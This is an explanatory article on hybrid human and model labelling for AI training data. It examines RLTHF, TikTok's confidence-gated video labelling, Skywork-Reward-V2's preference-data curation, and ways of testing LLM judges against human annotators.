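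Many projects rely on expert checks. For *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images, automated detectors suggested regions of each picture, the team kept only those that people confirmed, and experts verified the dataset. But a suggestion may also influence the expert who reviews it. To find out how much expertise helps, researchers would need to give experts and crowdworkers the same items, with and without suggestions, and compare their labels with reference labels made independently of the model.

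## RLTHF: sending people only the doubtful labels

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), a method developed at Microsoft, has a language model label all the preference pairs and asks people about only a few of them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *RLTHF* that this matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset with about 161,000 training pairs, people would label fewer than 10,000. The significance of the result depends on where the "human" labels came from, which the paper explains in an appendix.

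### How the method picks the pairs

GPT-4o first picks the better of two answers to each prompt, using a task description and a list of criteria. Xu and colleagues deliberately didn't polish these instructions, because a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not be allowed to see all of those customers' data.

They then train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and use it to score the same pairs. Each pair gets a margin, which is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A large positive margin means that the reward model's scores strongly support the label. The margin is negative when the rejected answer scores higher, which can happen even though the reward model was trained on that label, because it mostly learns patterns that many labels share. If GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that mention the main question in a post, but once picks a summary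 that leaves it out, the reward model may well give the rejected summary a higher score.

The method ranks the margins from highest to lowest and finds two points where the slope of the resulting curve changes sharply. GPT-4o's labels are most likely to be right for pairs above the first point, the "elbow", and are doubtful for pairs below the second, the "knee". The method also marks a "reflection point", where the margin is as far below zero as the elbow is above it. Below that point, the reward model's scores contradict the label so strongly that the method flips it without asking anyone. People start labelling at the reflection point and work upwards until they use up the round's budget.

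Here are five invented pairs, with the elbow at 2.0, the knee at 0.5 and the reflection point at −2.0:

| Pair | Score of GPT-4o's choice | Score of the other answer | Margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | −0.4 | 3.5 | Keeps GPT-4o's label |
| B | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Sits out the next round of training |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Second in line for a person |
| D | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 | First in line for a person |
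| E | −1.4 | 1.2 | −2.6 | Gets the opposite label automatically |

Suppose the budget covers two human labels, and a person overturns GPT-4o's choice on D and confirms it on C. The next reward model trains on A once and on C and D four times each. Xu and colleagues call this repetition "amplification". Without it, the few human labels would have little influence among thousands of labels from GPT-4o.

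Leaving out pairs like B is called back-off. A back-off ratio sets how far above the knee a pair must be to enter the training set. A high ratio gives cleaner labels but less varied data, so Xu and colleagues started at 60% and lowered it to 10% in later rounds. The new reward model ranks the pairs again, and people label the next batch.

To save more labour, the method runs on a random sample of a quarter of the dataset. Each round uses human labels for 4% of the sample, or 1% of the whole dataset. The 6% in the headline result is therefore about a quarter of the pairs in the sample. The reward model from the last round then labels the full dataset.

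### What the targeted labels achieved

Xu and colleagues measured how often the reward model picked the answer labelled as better in pairs kept out of training. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when 6% of the labels came from people. On TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Reward models trained on the relabelled full datasets did slightly better, at 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

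Having people label the same number of random pairs helped little. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much per human label, which implies that the random labels added only about one point. This would be expected if about a quarter of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, since checking a random 6% of the dataset would then correct only about 1.5% of it.

The team also removed parts of the method, using the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the first labels. These are the accuracies after five rounds:

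| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Retraining the reward model on its own selections barely helped, and nor did adding human labels without changing the rest of the training data help much. The human labels made surprisingly little difference, given that they covered a fifth of the pairs in the working set by the fifth round. Xu and colleagues removed amplification and back-off together, so their separate contributions are unclear. In another experiment they kept back-off and varied amplification. Low amplification hurt mainly in the early rounds, so back-off may contribute more than amplification.

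Labelling in rounds was up to 4.2 points better than spending the whole budget at once. But smaller batches gave no clear benefit over larger ones, and every extra round adds training and waiting for annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend about two batches.

They then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels and compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on RLTHF's labels won 58.1% of the comparisons, against 55.7% with all the "human" labels and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.2%.

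Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all of these comparisons. Xu and colleagues chose it instead of a GPT model in case a GPT judge favoured models trained on GPT labels. With 4,000 test prompts, differences of about two points could arise by chance, so the lead over full human annotation is uncertain. The lead over GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF is much too large to be due to chance. A model judge's bias towards labels made by models can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's labels alone gave the worst result.

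### Where the "human" labels came from

The experiments simulated human annotators using the human labels already in HH-RLHF and TL;DR. Whenever the method called for a person, the team looked up the pair's label instead of collecting a new one. Researchers often do this, but Xu and colleagues changed the labels first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the label of every pair where the model scored the rejected answer higher. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment.

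Where the reward model disagreed with an annotator, the label was flipped to match the model, so every final label is the model's output. The annotators influenced these labels only by supplying the data that trained the model. "Full human annotation" here means that one reward model labeled every pair, and the 6% of "human" labels come from that same model.

The high accuracy on HH-RLHF supports this reading. If a model matches one annotator on 89.6% of pairs and would match a second equally often, it differs from one or the other on at most 20.8%. The two annotators can disagree only on those pairs, so they must agree on at least 79.2%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63%. That figure comes from about 320 examples, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the sample may have been a poor one,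 because the preference models also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Still, a gap of 16 points is hard to explain by an unlucky sample.

Other work also suggests that HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues trained a newer and slightly larger model on the whole training set, and it matched only 68.45% of the original test labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) added random errors to several preference datasets. Reward models' predictions became uncertain sooner on HH-RLHF than on most of the others, which suggests that it was noisier to begin with.

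The case is weaker for TL;DR, where the accuracy alone would not have revealed the flipping. Accuracy of 88.0% would require annotators to agree at least 76% of the time, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 77% agreement between researchers and labellers for that data.

It is possible to estimate what the HH-RLHF results would look like on the original labels. Suppose that 25% of the test labels were flipped too, and that RLTHF's errors are unrelated to which ones. RLTHF would match an original label if it matched the flipped version of an unflipped label, or missed the flipped version of a flipped one:

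0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25 = 0.70

The same calculation reduces GPT-4o's 74.7% to 62%. Song and colleagues report similar figures for the original labels. Models asked to pick the better answer matched about 63% of them, and their trained model matched 68.45%. On this estimate, RLTHF still helps, but by about 7 points instead of 15.

### Is flipping the labels reasonable?

Xu and colleagues flipped labels because RLTHF would otherwise keep requesting bad ones, since a reward model has low margins both on GPT-4o's mistakes and on pairs that annotators got wrong. They call this an unfair penalty because it comes from using old labels instead of asking people.

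A reward model can also be more accurate than the people who trained it, because random errors partly cancel out across thousands of labels. If HH-RLHF annotators are right 75% of the time and make independent errors, a model that matches 68.45% of their labels must be right about 87% of the time. Replacing their labels with the model's choices would then clearly improve the data. Training results offer some support for this. DPO had a win rate of 51.0% with the original HH-RLHF labels and 55.7% with the flipped labels. On TL;DR the gain was smaller, from 59.4% to 60.2%.

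However, a shared bias doesn't cancel out. If most annotators favour long answers, flipping reverses the labels of those who don't. Preferences also often have no true label, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. A flipped label may have been a mistake or a minority view, and the reward model's score can't show which.

A quarter may also be too many labels to flip. Song and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for wrong labels in random samples of HH-RLHF, and it flagged 14.9% of the training pairs and 18.4% of the test pairs. These figures are rough, because models disagree about what counts as an error. Two other models both agreed with Gemini on only 38 of the 191 test errors it confirmed.

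### What the result supports

The comparison between RLTHF and random selection is fair because both used the same flipped labels. It shows that choosing pairs by margin works much better than choosing them at random when the annotator is perfectly consistent, which real annotators are not.

The claim that RLTHF matches full human annotation is much less secure. The "human" labels came from a reward model trained on all 161,000 original labels, so even the 6% contained information from the whole dataset. A company starting with unlabelled data would have no such model. Its annotators would also make more mistakes than usual, because the method sends them the pairs that are hardest to judge. Amplification would then repeat each mistake four times. Xu and colleagues suggest that people would make fewer mistakes with fewer pairs to label, but they don't test this.

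One remedy would be to have three people label each doubtful pair. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. The number of human labels would rise from 6% to 18% of the dataset's size, still far fewer than labeling every pair would require. An experiment with new annotators could show whether this is enough, and whether RLTHF keeps its advantage over random selection when the answers are noisy.

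### Confidence gates and learned routers

RLTHF has to train a reward model before it can decide which pairs to send to people. A simpler and more common rule is a confidence gate, which accepts a model's label if the model's confidence passes a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person. Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024) teach this in *Hands-On Tutorial* as a standard part of labelling projects that combine people and models.

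*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels videos that may break its content rules. TikTok uses the labels to measure how common each problem is and to train the smaller models that monitor the platform. For each video, a model estimates the probability of a violation. The system accepts "violation" above an upper threshold and "no violation" below a lower one, and sends the remaining videos to a person. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, it would accept the labels for videos scored 0.95 and 0.04 but send a person the video scored 0.6. If that person agrees with the model, the label stands. If not, a second person labels the video and the majority decides.

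Chen and colleagues considered using a second model instead, but models tend to give the same label, so the extra vote would rarely change the outcome. This matters most when the models are wrong together. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show that a checking rule that treats their votes as independent can become almost certain of a wrong label.

Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many combinations and looking for the one that let the model label the most videos while keeping overall quality at least as high as that of human labelling. For sexually suggestive content, the best combination would have let the model label 38.2% of videos. In deployment, human labour fell by 27% for this content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotional content.

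"No worse than people" was a modest standard for sexually suggestive content, because the human labels had an F1 of only 0.730. If precision and recall were equal, people missed 27% of the violations, and 27% of the videos they flagged contained no violation.

A gate can also send doubtful items to a better model. When TikTok's fast classifier was unsure, Chen and colleagues tried passing the video to a slower AI agent that could look up past examples, read a longer version of the rules and zoom in on parts of a frame. On sexually suggestive content, the combination reached an F1 of 81.3 out of 100, compared with 62.2 for the classifier alone and 76.5 for the agent alone.

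Learned routers use past results to predict where a person's label will be most useful. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda and colleagues, is an early example for preference data. They had both human and AI labels for the pairs in MultiPref, and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They then fitted a model to predict how well a reward model would perform based on which kinds of pairs had human labels, and used it to choose which pairs to send to people. Unlike RLTHF, this method is meant to select pairs where a human label would improve the final reward model, whether or not the AI label is doubtful. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

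*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) applies a learned router to e-commerce labels. The router estimates whether a model can label an item directly, would do better by reasoning first, or would be unreliable either way, in which case a person labels it. The evaluation treats the person's label as correct, although the paper acknowledges that people can be inconsistent, particularly on subjective rules. As with RLTHF, the results may look better or worse than they would with more reliable labels.

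### When the model is confidently wrong

All of these rules save labour by leaving some items unread, so they can miss errors that don't look doubtful. In an example from the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other gives a detailed explanation with several errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Anthropic's researchers considered the honest answer better, but their preference models strongly preferred the detailed one. The researchers had written both answers, so the pair was unlike the training data.

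Suppose a labelling model has the same weakness and picks the detailed answer with 98% confidence. A confidence gate accepts the label. RLTHF might still catch the error if it is isolated, because its reward model learns from all the other labels and could score the honest answer higher. But if the labelling model always picks detailed answers over honest admissions of ignorance, the reward model learns the same preference. The wrong labels then get large positive margins and stay in the training data. If the labelling model occasionally picks the honest answer, that label may get a large negative margin, in which case RLTHF will flip it from right to wrong.

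RLTHF has one safeguard against this. Before the first round, people check a few of the pairs with the highest margins, and if they often disagree with the labels, the developers revise the instructions. But the check covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. An error that affected 2% of the trusted pairs would appear about three times in a sample of that size, and the developers could easily mistake it for ordinary disagreement.

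Sending people only the items on which models disagree leaves the same gap. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark on whether companies follow international accounting standards, used three language models to label its items. People then reviewed the 8,839 items on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels. The other 11,161 went into training without human review, including any that all three models had got wrong.

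A learned router has a better chance, because it doesn't have to rely on the labelling model's confidence. If earlier human labels show that the model often fails when one answer admits ignorance, the router can send such pairs to people however confident the model is. But people must first have labelled enough such pairs, including ones on which the model seemed sure, so the router will probably miss a new kind of error.

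Comparing similar items can also reveal errors that look normal on their own. Song and colleagues showed a model a labelled pair, followed by a similar one, and measured how much the first pair changed the probability of the second pair's label. Methods that scored each pair separately missed more than 99% of the labels that seemed plausible until the model had seen similar pairs. Gemini found fault with 32.4% of the pairs this comparison flagged, about twice the rate for random pairs. The approach finds labels that conflict with those of similar pairs, so it would miss an error that the labelling model makes consistently.

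At TikTok, some confident errors are likely because the model receives only a sample of a video's frames and a transcript. It can miss fast movements between frames and sounds that the transcript leaves out, so a video that breaks the rules only through its soundtrack could get a score close to zero and pass the gate as harmless. Chen and colleagues say such cases are relatively rare. Quality-control staff have some chance of finding these errors because they check a sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as for human labels. Labels corrected after appeals also go back into training, but appeals mostly reveal videos that the system wrongly flagged, because creators have little reason to report a violation that it missed.

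## Skywork-Reward-V2: curating 40 million preference pairs

Checks like TikTok's show how often a system's confident labels are wrong. People's labels can also show which kinds of items a model gets wrong, so developers can collect more training data of those kinds. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese technology company Kunlun, used this idea to curate SynPref-40M, a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process and the eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, trained on the resulting data.

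The team took existing pairs from more than 40 public sources instead of generating new answers. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. Every pair came with a label, but models had also produced many of these. The labels varied in quality, so the main task was to decide which ones to trust.

### Stage 1: learning from the reward model's mistakes

Suppose one pair has two answers to the question "What is 350°F in Celsius?" Answer A gives 177°C in a single line. Answer B gives the wrong temperature, 162°C, but adds a neat table and baking tips. The public dataset labels B as the preferred answer.

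Language models first write notes on the pair, giving the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what a good answer should offer, and a guideline for judging this pair. In this example, the guideline might be that a correct temperature matters more than presentation. When people checked the notes for 500 pairs, they agreed with the task type 96.2% of the time and with the "objective" or "subjective" label 87.4% of the time. They rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

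An annotator then decides which answer is better, using the notes and a written protocol. Under the protocol, annotators may use search engines and leading language models, but they may not leave the decision to a model. To save time on objective pairs, a model marks each answer as correct or incorrect beforehand. Annotators drop pairs they can't decide. In the example, the annotator checks the conversion and prefers A, and that preference becomes the gold label.

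Annotators therefore chose many of these gold labels after seeing a model's verdict. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, this kind of help made people worse at judging sentences the model had got wrong. Liu and colleagues don't measure how often the verdicts swayed their annotators.

The labels that models make are silver labels. The first gold and silver labels came from an 80,000-pair dataset that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had selected from public data for Skywork's first reward models. In each round, the team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver labels and keeps the version that best predicts the gold ones. For every gold pair, it then calculates p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. This determines k, the number of similar pairs to retrieve from the pool:

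k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

If the reward model gives the correct oven answer a probability of 0.3, its prediction is wrong, and the team retrieves eight similar pairs. At a probability of 0.6, the prediction is correct but uncertain, so the team retrieves four pairs (8 × 0.4 = 3.2, rounded up). At 0.9, the team retrieves one (8 × 0.1 = 0.8, rounded up).

A mistake brings in eight pairs, and a correct prediction brings in at most four. Suppose the model gets 75 of 100 gold pairs right, each with p = 0.9, and the other 25 wrong. The mistakes bring in 200 pairs and the correct predictions 75, so about 73% of the new data resembles pairs the model got wrong. The rest gives some coverage of areas where the model seems reliable.

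The search compares the conversations and the notes, but not the answers, so the oven pair will probably retrieve other temperature conversions. If the reward model chose B because of its neat table, pairs on any subject in which good formatting hides an error might be more useful, but the search will find these only if the notes describe them in similar terms.

A group of language models then labels the retrieved pairs. Their prompt contains most of the annotators' guidelines and up to eight similar gold pairs, so the prompt for another conversion might show that people preferred the plain correct answer about the oven. Each model judges a pair several times, with the order of the answers randomised, and the team combines the judgments within each model and then across models. The team adds the results to the silver labels and any new human labels to the gold ones, then starts the next round.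 Stage 1 had eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs.

Skywork-Reward-V2 uses gold labels to find the reward model's mistakes, much as PRM800K used an answer key to find convincing solutions that were wrong. But most of the items Skywork-Reward-V2 selects go to language models, rather than to people as in PRM800K.

### Stage 2: filtering the rest without people

About 39 million pairs remained, too many even for language models to label at reasonable cost, so the team filtered them with two reward models. One was the best reward model from Stage 1, trained on silver labels, and the other was trained only on gold labels.

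If the best reward model agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair doesn't need a new one. Otherwise, language models judge it with the help of similar gold pairs, as in Stage 1. An existing label survives if the gold-only model agrees with it and either the best model or the language models do too:

| Gold-only model | Best reward model | Language models | Existing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Not needed | Kept |
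| Agrees | Disagrees | Agree | Kept |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagree | Not kept |
| Disagrees | Agrees or disagrees | Agree or disagree | Not kept |

About 5 million pairs passed this test without any new notes or labels. After both stages, the team had 26 million pairs for training, some relabelled by language models, and a pool of 14 million discarded pairs.

Skywork-Reward-V2 then tried to use the discarded pool by reversing every label in it. A preference pair has only two answers, so if a label is wrong, its reverse is right. Reversing the whole pool therefore improves the data only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 70% are wrong, for example, 70% of the reversed labels are right. RLTHF also reverses labels without asking anyone, but only those that its reward model strongly contradicts.

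Training on all 40 million pairs raised the largest model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.7 to 88.6. In discussing its limitations, the paper calls this finding purely empirical and says the team lacked the resources to verify the discarded pool rigorously. In a smaller check in the appendix, people agreed with 92% of a sample of reversed labels and 86% of a sample of kept ones, which is encouraging.

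If those samples are representative of the 40 million pairs, people would disagree with 41% of the original labels, about 12.9 million in the discarded pool and 3.6 million among those the filter kept. Some of these labels may not be mistakes, since people often disagree with each other too, but this much disagreement would explain why such a large pool was of little use before curation.

### What each part contributed

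Liu and colleagues tested uncurated data using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the original small dataset. With curation, scores rose as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

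Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, also found that careful selection can make up for a smaller dataset. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on a third of a dataset, choosing prompts where all the answers were good and of similar quality. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, the model won 17.7% of comparisons, against 18.2% after training on the full dataset and 13.5% after training on a random third. But the two projects differ on what to select, since Skywork's annotators often dropped choices between similar answers as undecidable.

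Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on the first round of Stage 1 to measure the effects of different parts of their method. Both started from a reward model that scored 71.0 on average. In the first, labels from language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be random variation. Adding human curation brought the gain to 2.3 points, and including retrieved gold examples in the language models' prompts added another 0.9.

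The second experiment varied how people made the gold labels:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the models' notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, so they couldn't rely on remembering their earlier answers. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling is therefore too small to mean much, and the extra 0.7 points from the notes is only slightly larger than that difference. The gain from the full protocol is much clearer.

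Most of the improvement appeared only when people could consult search engines and language models, which complicates the paper's conclusion that human curation is crucial. But language models on their own added almost nothing, so the benefit seems to come from combining people and models. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit is due to search, because the full protocol adds several kinds of help at once.

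The 3.2 points also aren't the effect of better gold labels alone, because the rest of the pipeline stayed in place and the better labels gave the language models better examples. The 2.3 and 0.9 points in the first experiment add up to the same total, which suggests that both experiments ended with the same complete pipeline.

Both cover only one round, because repeating nine months of labelling under every condition was impractical. A gain of 0.9 points in the first round could grow as the gold set expands or disappear as the reward model improves.

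One other experiment did run for eight rounds. It used the best reward model and language models to filter the data, but no gold examples or other human guidance. These are the scores after the eighth round:

| | Uncurated data | Filtered data | Filtered data plus reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Without human guidance | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the full method scores eight to nine points higher than the version without people. On filtered data alone, the gap is 4.8 points. The rest comes from reversing labels, which adds 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it. This difference makes sense because a filter that can't accurately identify wrong labels will reverse many correct ones.

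### How many pairs people labelled

The paper says that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the true number is probably much lower. A team of fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. At that pace, they would have labelled 78,000 to 117,000 pairs, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the 40 million.

Each human label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so all the human labels would have cost between about $8,000 and $82,000, not counting the language models or the training. The paper also suggests how to spend a budget of $50,000, but its plan would exceed that amount. It spends $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and $25,000 on 500,000 silver ones, which leaves nothing for the several million Stage 2 pairs it also includes. At the suggested one cent per pair, two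 million of them would cost another $20,000.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed when they independently followed the full protocol. Instead, they had the gold pairs labelled again in four ways and compared the results with the original gold labels:

| Who labelled the pairs again | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
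| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The second row comes closest to measuring agreement between annotators, but its annotators couldn't use language models, while the original annotators could. This difference also favours the methods that use models. If a model's mistake had misled the original annotator, a similar model might well repeat it and be scored as correct. The 93% therefore shows only that the guided models can reproduce this team's labels, not that they judge better than people.

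The annotators also dropped pairs they couldn't decide and prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones. The gold set is therefore easier than the full collection, and agreement on it is weak evidence of agreement on pairs that are hard to decide. The paper acknowledges that following set criteria for each pair makes labels more consistent but may lose minority preferences.

### Can the filter entrench its own errors?

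Suppose the best reward model undervalues short answers. If it controlled the filter, it would keep wrong labels that favour long answers and reject correct labels that favour short ones. Reversing the rejected labels would create more wrong examples, and the next reward model would learn a stronger bias against short answers.

The gold-only model is a safeguard because it doesn't learn from silver labels. It can reject a wrong label that the best model approves. If the best model rejects a correct label, that label can still be kept if the gold-only model and the language models agree with it.

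But nothing corrects the gold-only model when it rejects a correct label. The pair loses its label even if the best model and the language models both support it, and in the 40-million-pair version that label may end up reversed. The gold-only model therefore has to be more accurate than the other one, and the check on samples of kept and reversed labels suggests that it is:

| Model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
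|---|---|---|
| Two first-generation Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from Stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold-only model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold-only models together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two first-generation models worked no better than using the stronger one alone, perhaps because they had learned from the same data and so made similar mistakes. Combining the best and gold-only models, which were trained on different labels, did help. Most of the accuracy came from the gold-only model, even though people had probably labelled only about 100,000 pairs.

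Liu and colleagues don't say how many pairs people judged in this check, so the margins of error are unknown. They tested agreement between the two reward models, but not the part of the rule that lets the language models save a label. And if the people doing the check used the same criteria as the annotators, they wouldn't catch any bias in those criteria.

Such a bias would spread widely, because the gold labels are used to test the reward model, determine which pairs to retrieve, guide the language models and train the gold-only model. Language models could also have influenced the gold labels through the notes and verdicts that annotators saw. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to another possible source of shared errors, the language model from which each reward model starts. If both filters start from the same language model, training them on different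 labels may not remove their shared biases.

Even if the 86% figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the errors among the other 14% are scattered, and so likely to average out in training, or share a bias. To check, the team could have new annotators label random samples of kept and reversed pairs without help from models, then compare the errors by answer length, style and subject.

### How the models have fared since

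On the seven benchmarks in the paper, the model trained on all 40 million pairs averaged 88.6, against 73.5 for the previous best open reward model. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers, thought such large gains on every benchmark looked too good to be true. Wang pointed out that most of the benchmarks' questions and answers had been public for months, while Skywork had not released its training data and had no plans to.

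Wang tested the models on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks. The questions tell the answering model to repeat the letter of its choice five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is correct:

| Reward model | Original questions | Without the repeated letters |
|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% |
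| V2, Llama 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| First generation, Llama 8B (v0.2) | 59.7% | 53.9% |

The model with the reversed pairs lost 21 correct answers and the other lost seven, so it went from nine answers ahead to five behind. This suggests that it had learned something specific to the format of these questions. The test is small, and it doesn't show that benchmark questions were in the training data, as Wang acknowledges. But it is a good reason to be cautious about the 40-million-pair model's extra points.

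Wang also found it suspicious that the Llama model did much better than the newer Qwen3 model of the same size after training on the same data. He gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but these match the gaps for the Llama model trained on the extra reversed pairs. When both models are trained on the same 26 million pairs, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points, which are still large.

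Skywork's original 80,000-pair dataset overlapped with RewardBench, then the main test of reward models, and the team removed 4,957 pairs from the next version, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). SynPref-40M started from that cleaned version.

For the new dataset, Liu and colleagues removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for matches as short as five, this time including the answers, and a language model judged that none of the new matches were real overlaps. These checks make direct copying less likely, but a reworded question could still get through. The results on *RewardBench 2* (2025) offer some reassurance because that benchmark uses new prompts from people. The 26-million-pair model scored 84.1 on it, compared with 76.5 for the previous best open reward model in the team's main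 comparison.

Wang also objected that the team hadn't shown that its reward models helped train language models. The March 2026 revision of the paper adds such a test. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on 26 million pairs, compared with 34.4 using Skywork's first-generation 27-billion-parameter reward model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 52.3 and 49.0. These results are better evidence of practical value than more reward-model benchmarks would be, but language models also judge the answers on these chat benchmarks, and the team ran the tests itself.

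Many later comparisons copy the published scores, so they don't provide independent evidence. *Skill-RM* (2026) copies the scores for the two V2 models in its table, although its researchers re-ran some of the other models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints V2's RM-Bench scores too, but its researchers also trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's older 80,000-pair dataset. The resulting reward model scored 66.9 on RM-Bench, while the same base model scored 86.1 when Liu and colleagues trained it on their new dataset. The two teams may have trained their models differently, but a gap of 19 points suggests that the new data made a large difference on this benchmark. The gap doesn't rule out overlap between the new data and the benchmark's questions.

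*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares several ways of judging answers on three benchmarks. A reward model labeled only "Skywork" has the highest average, at 90.3. This is probably the 26-million-pair Llama model, since the two have the same safety score on *RewardBench 2*. But on questions that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, "Skywork" scored 64.1, while a method that judges answers against learned written criteria scored 81.9.

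## Testing whether a model may label without people

Whether a model can replace annotators depends on the task and on who the annotators are, so a developer has to compare the model with the annotators on the labels it would take over. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, the "Skywork" reward model had a high average but did much worse than a rival method on questions about precise instructions. A developer who saw only the average might let the model label those questions without people.

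### Why human-level agreement can mislead

Developers often justify automatic labels by showing that a model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but the two figures may come from different comparisons. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to rate how technical and how helpful a chatbot's answers were. To check the judges, the researchers had three people rate each of 198 answers and averaged their scores. The judges' correlations with this average were 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that averaging smooths out individual noise, so the judges had an easier comparison than the people did.

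The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose each annotator's score combines a view that all annotators share with independent noise, and the scores of any two annotators have a correlation of r. A new annotator who is exactly as noisy as the others will have a correlation with the average of three of

r × √(3 / (1 + 2r)).

If r is 0.40, this comes to 0.52. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 would therefore seem to beat people, who have 0.40, even though one more annotator of the same quality would have done slightly better than the judge.

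Overall agreement can also hide failures on rare items. Suppose a model checks 10,000 answers and flags 200 as unsafe. People review all 200, along with a random 200 of the other 9,800. They confirm 160 of the flags and find four unsafe answers among the ones the model passed. Four in 200 scales up to 196 in 9,800, so the model caught about 160 of 356 unsafe answers, or 45%. It still agrees with people on 97.6% of all answers. The 45% is rough because it depends on the four unsafe answers found in the sample, and the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

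Hard items cause similar problems. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, a majority vote of participants outperformed the AI rater on the sentences where the rater's confidence was lowest.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) make the comparison fairer by measuring the model and each person against the same reference. At least three people label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and, for each item, checks whether that person's label or the model's matches more of the remaining people's labels. If both match the same number, the item is a tie.

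With three annotators and two possible answers, only two kinds of item affect the result. When all three annotators agree and the model differs, the annotator left out is closer than the model, whichever one that is. When one annotator disagrees with the other two and the model sides with the majority, the model is closer than the dissenter. All other comparisons are ties.

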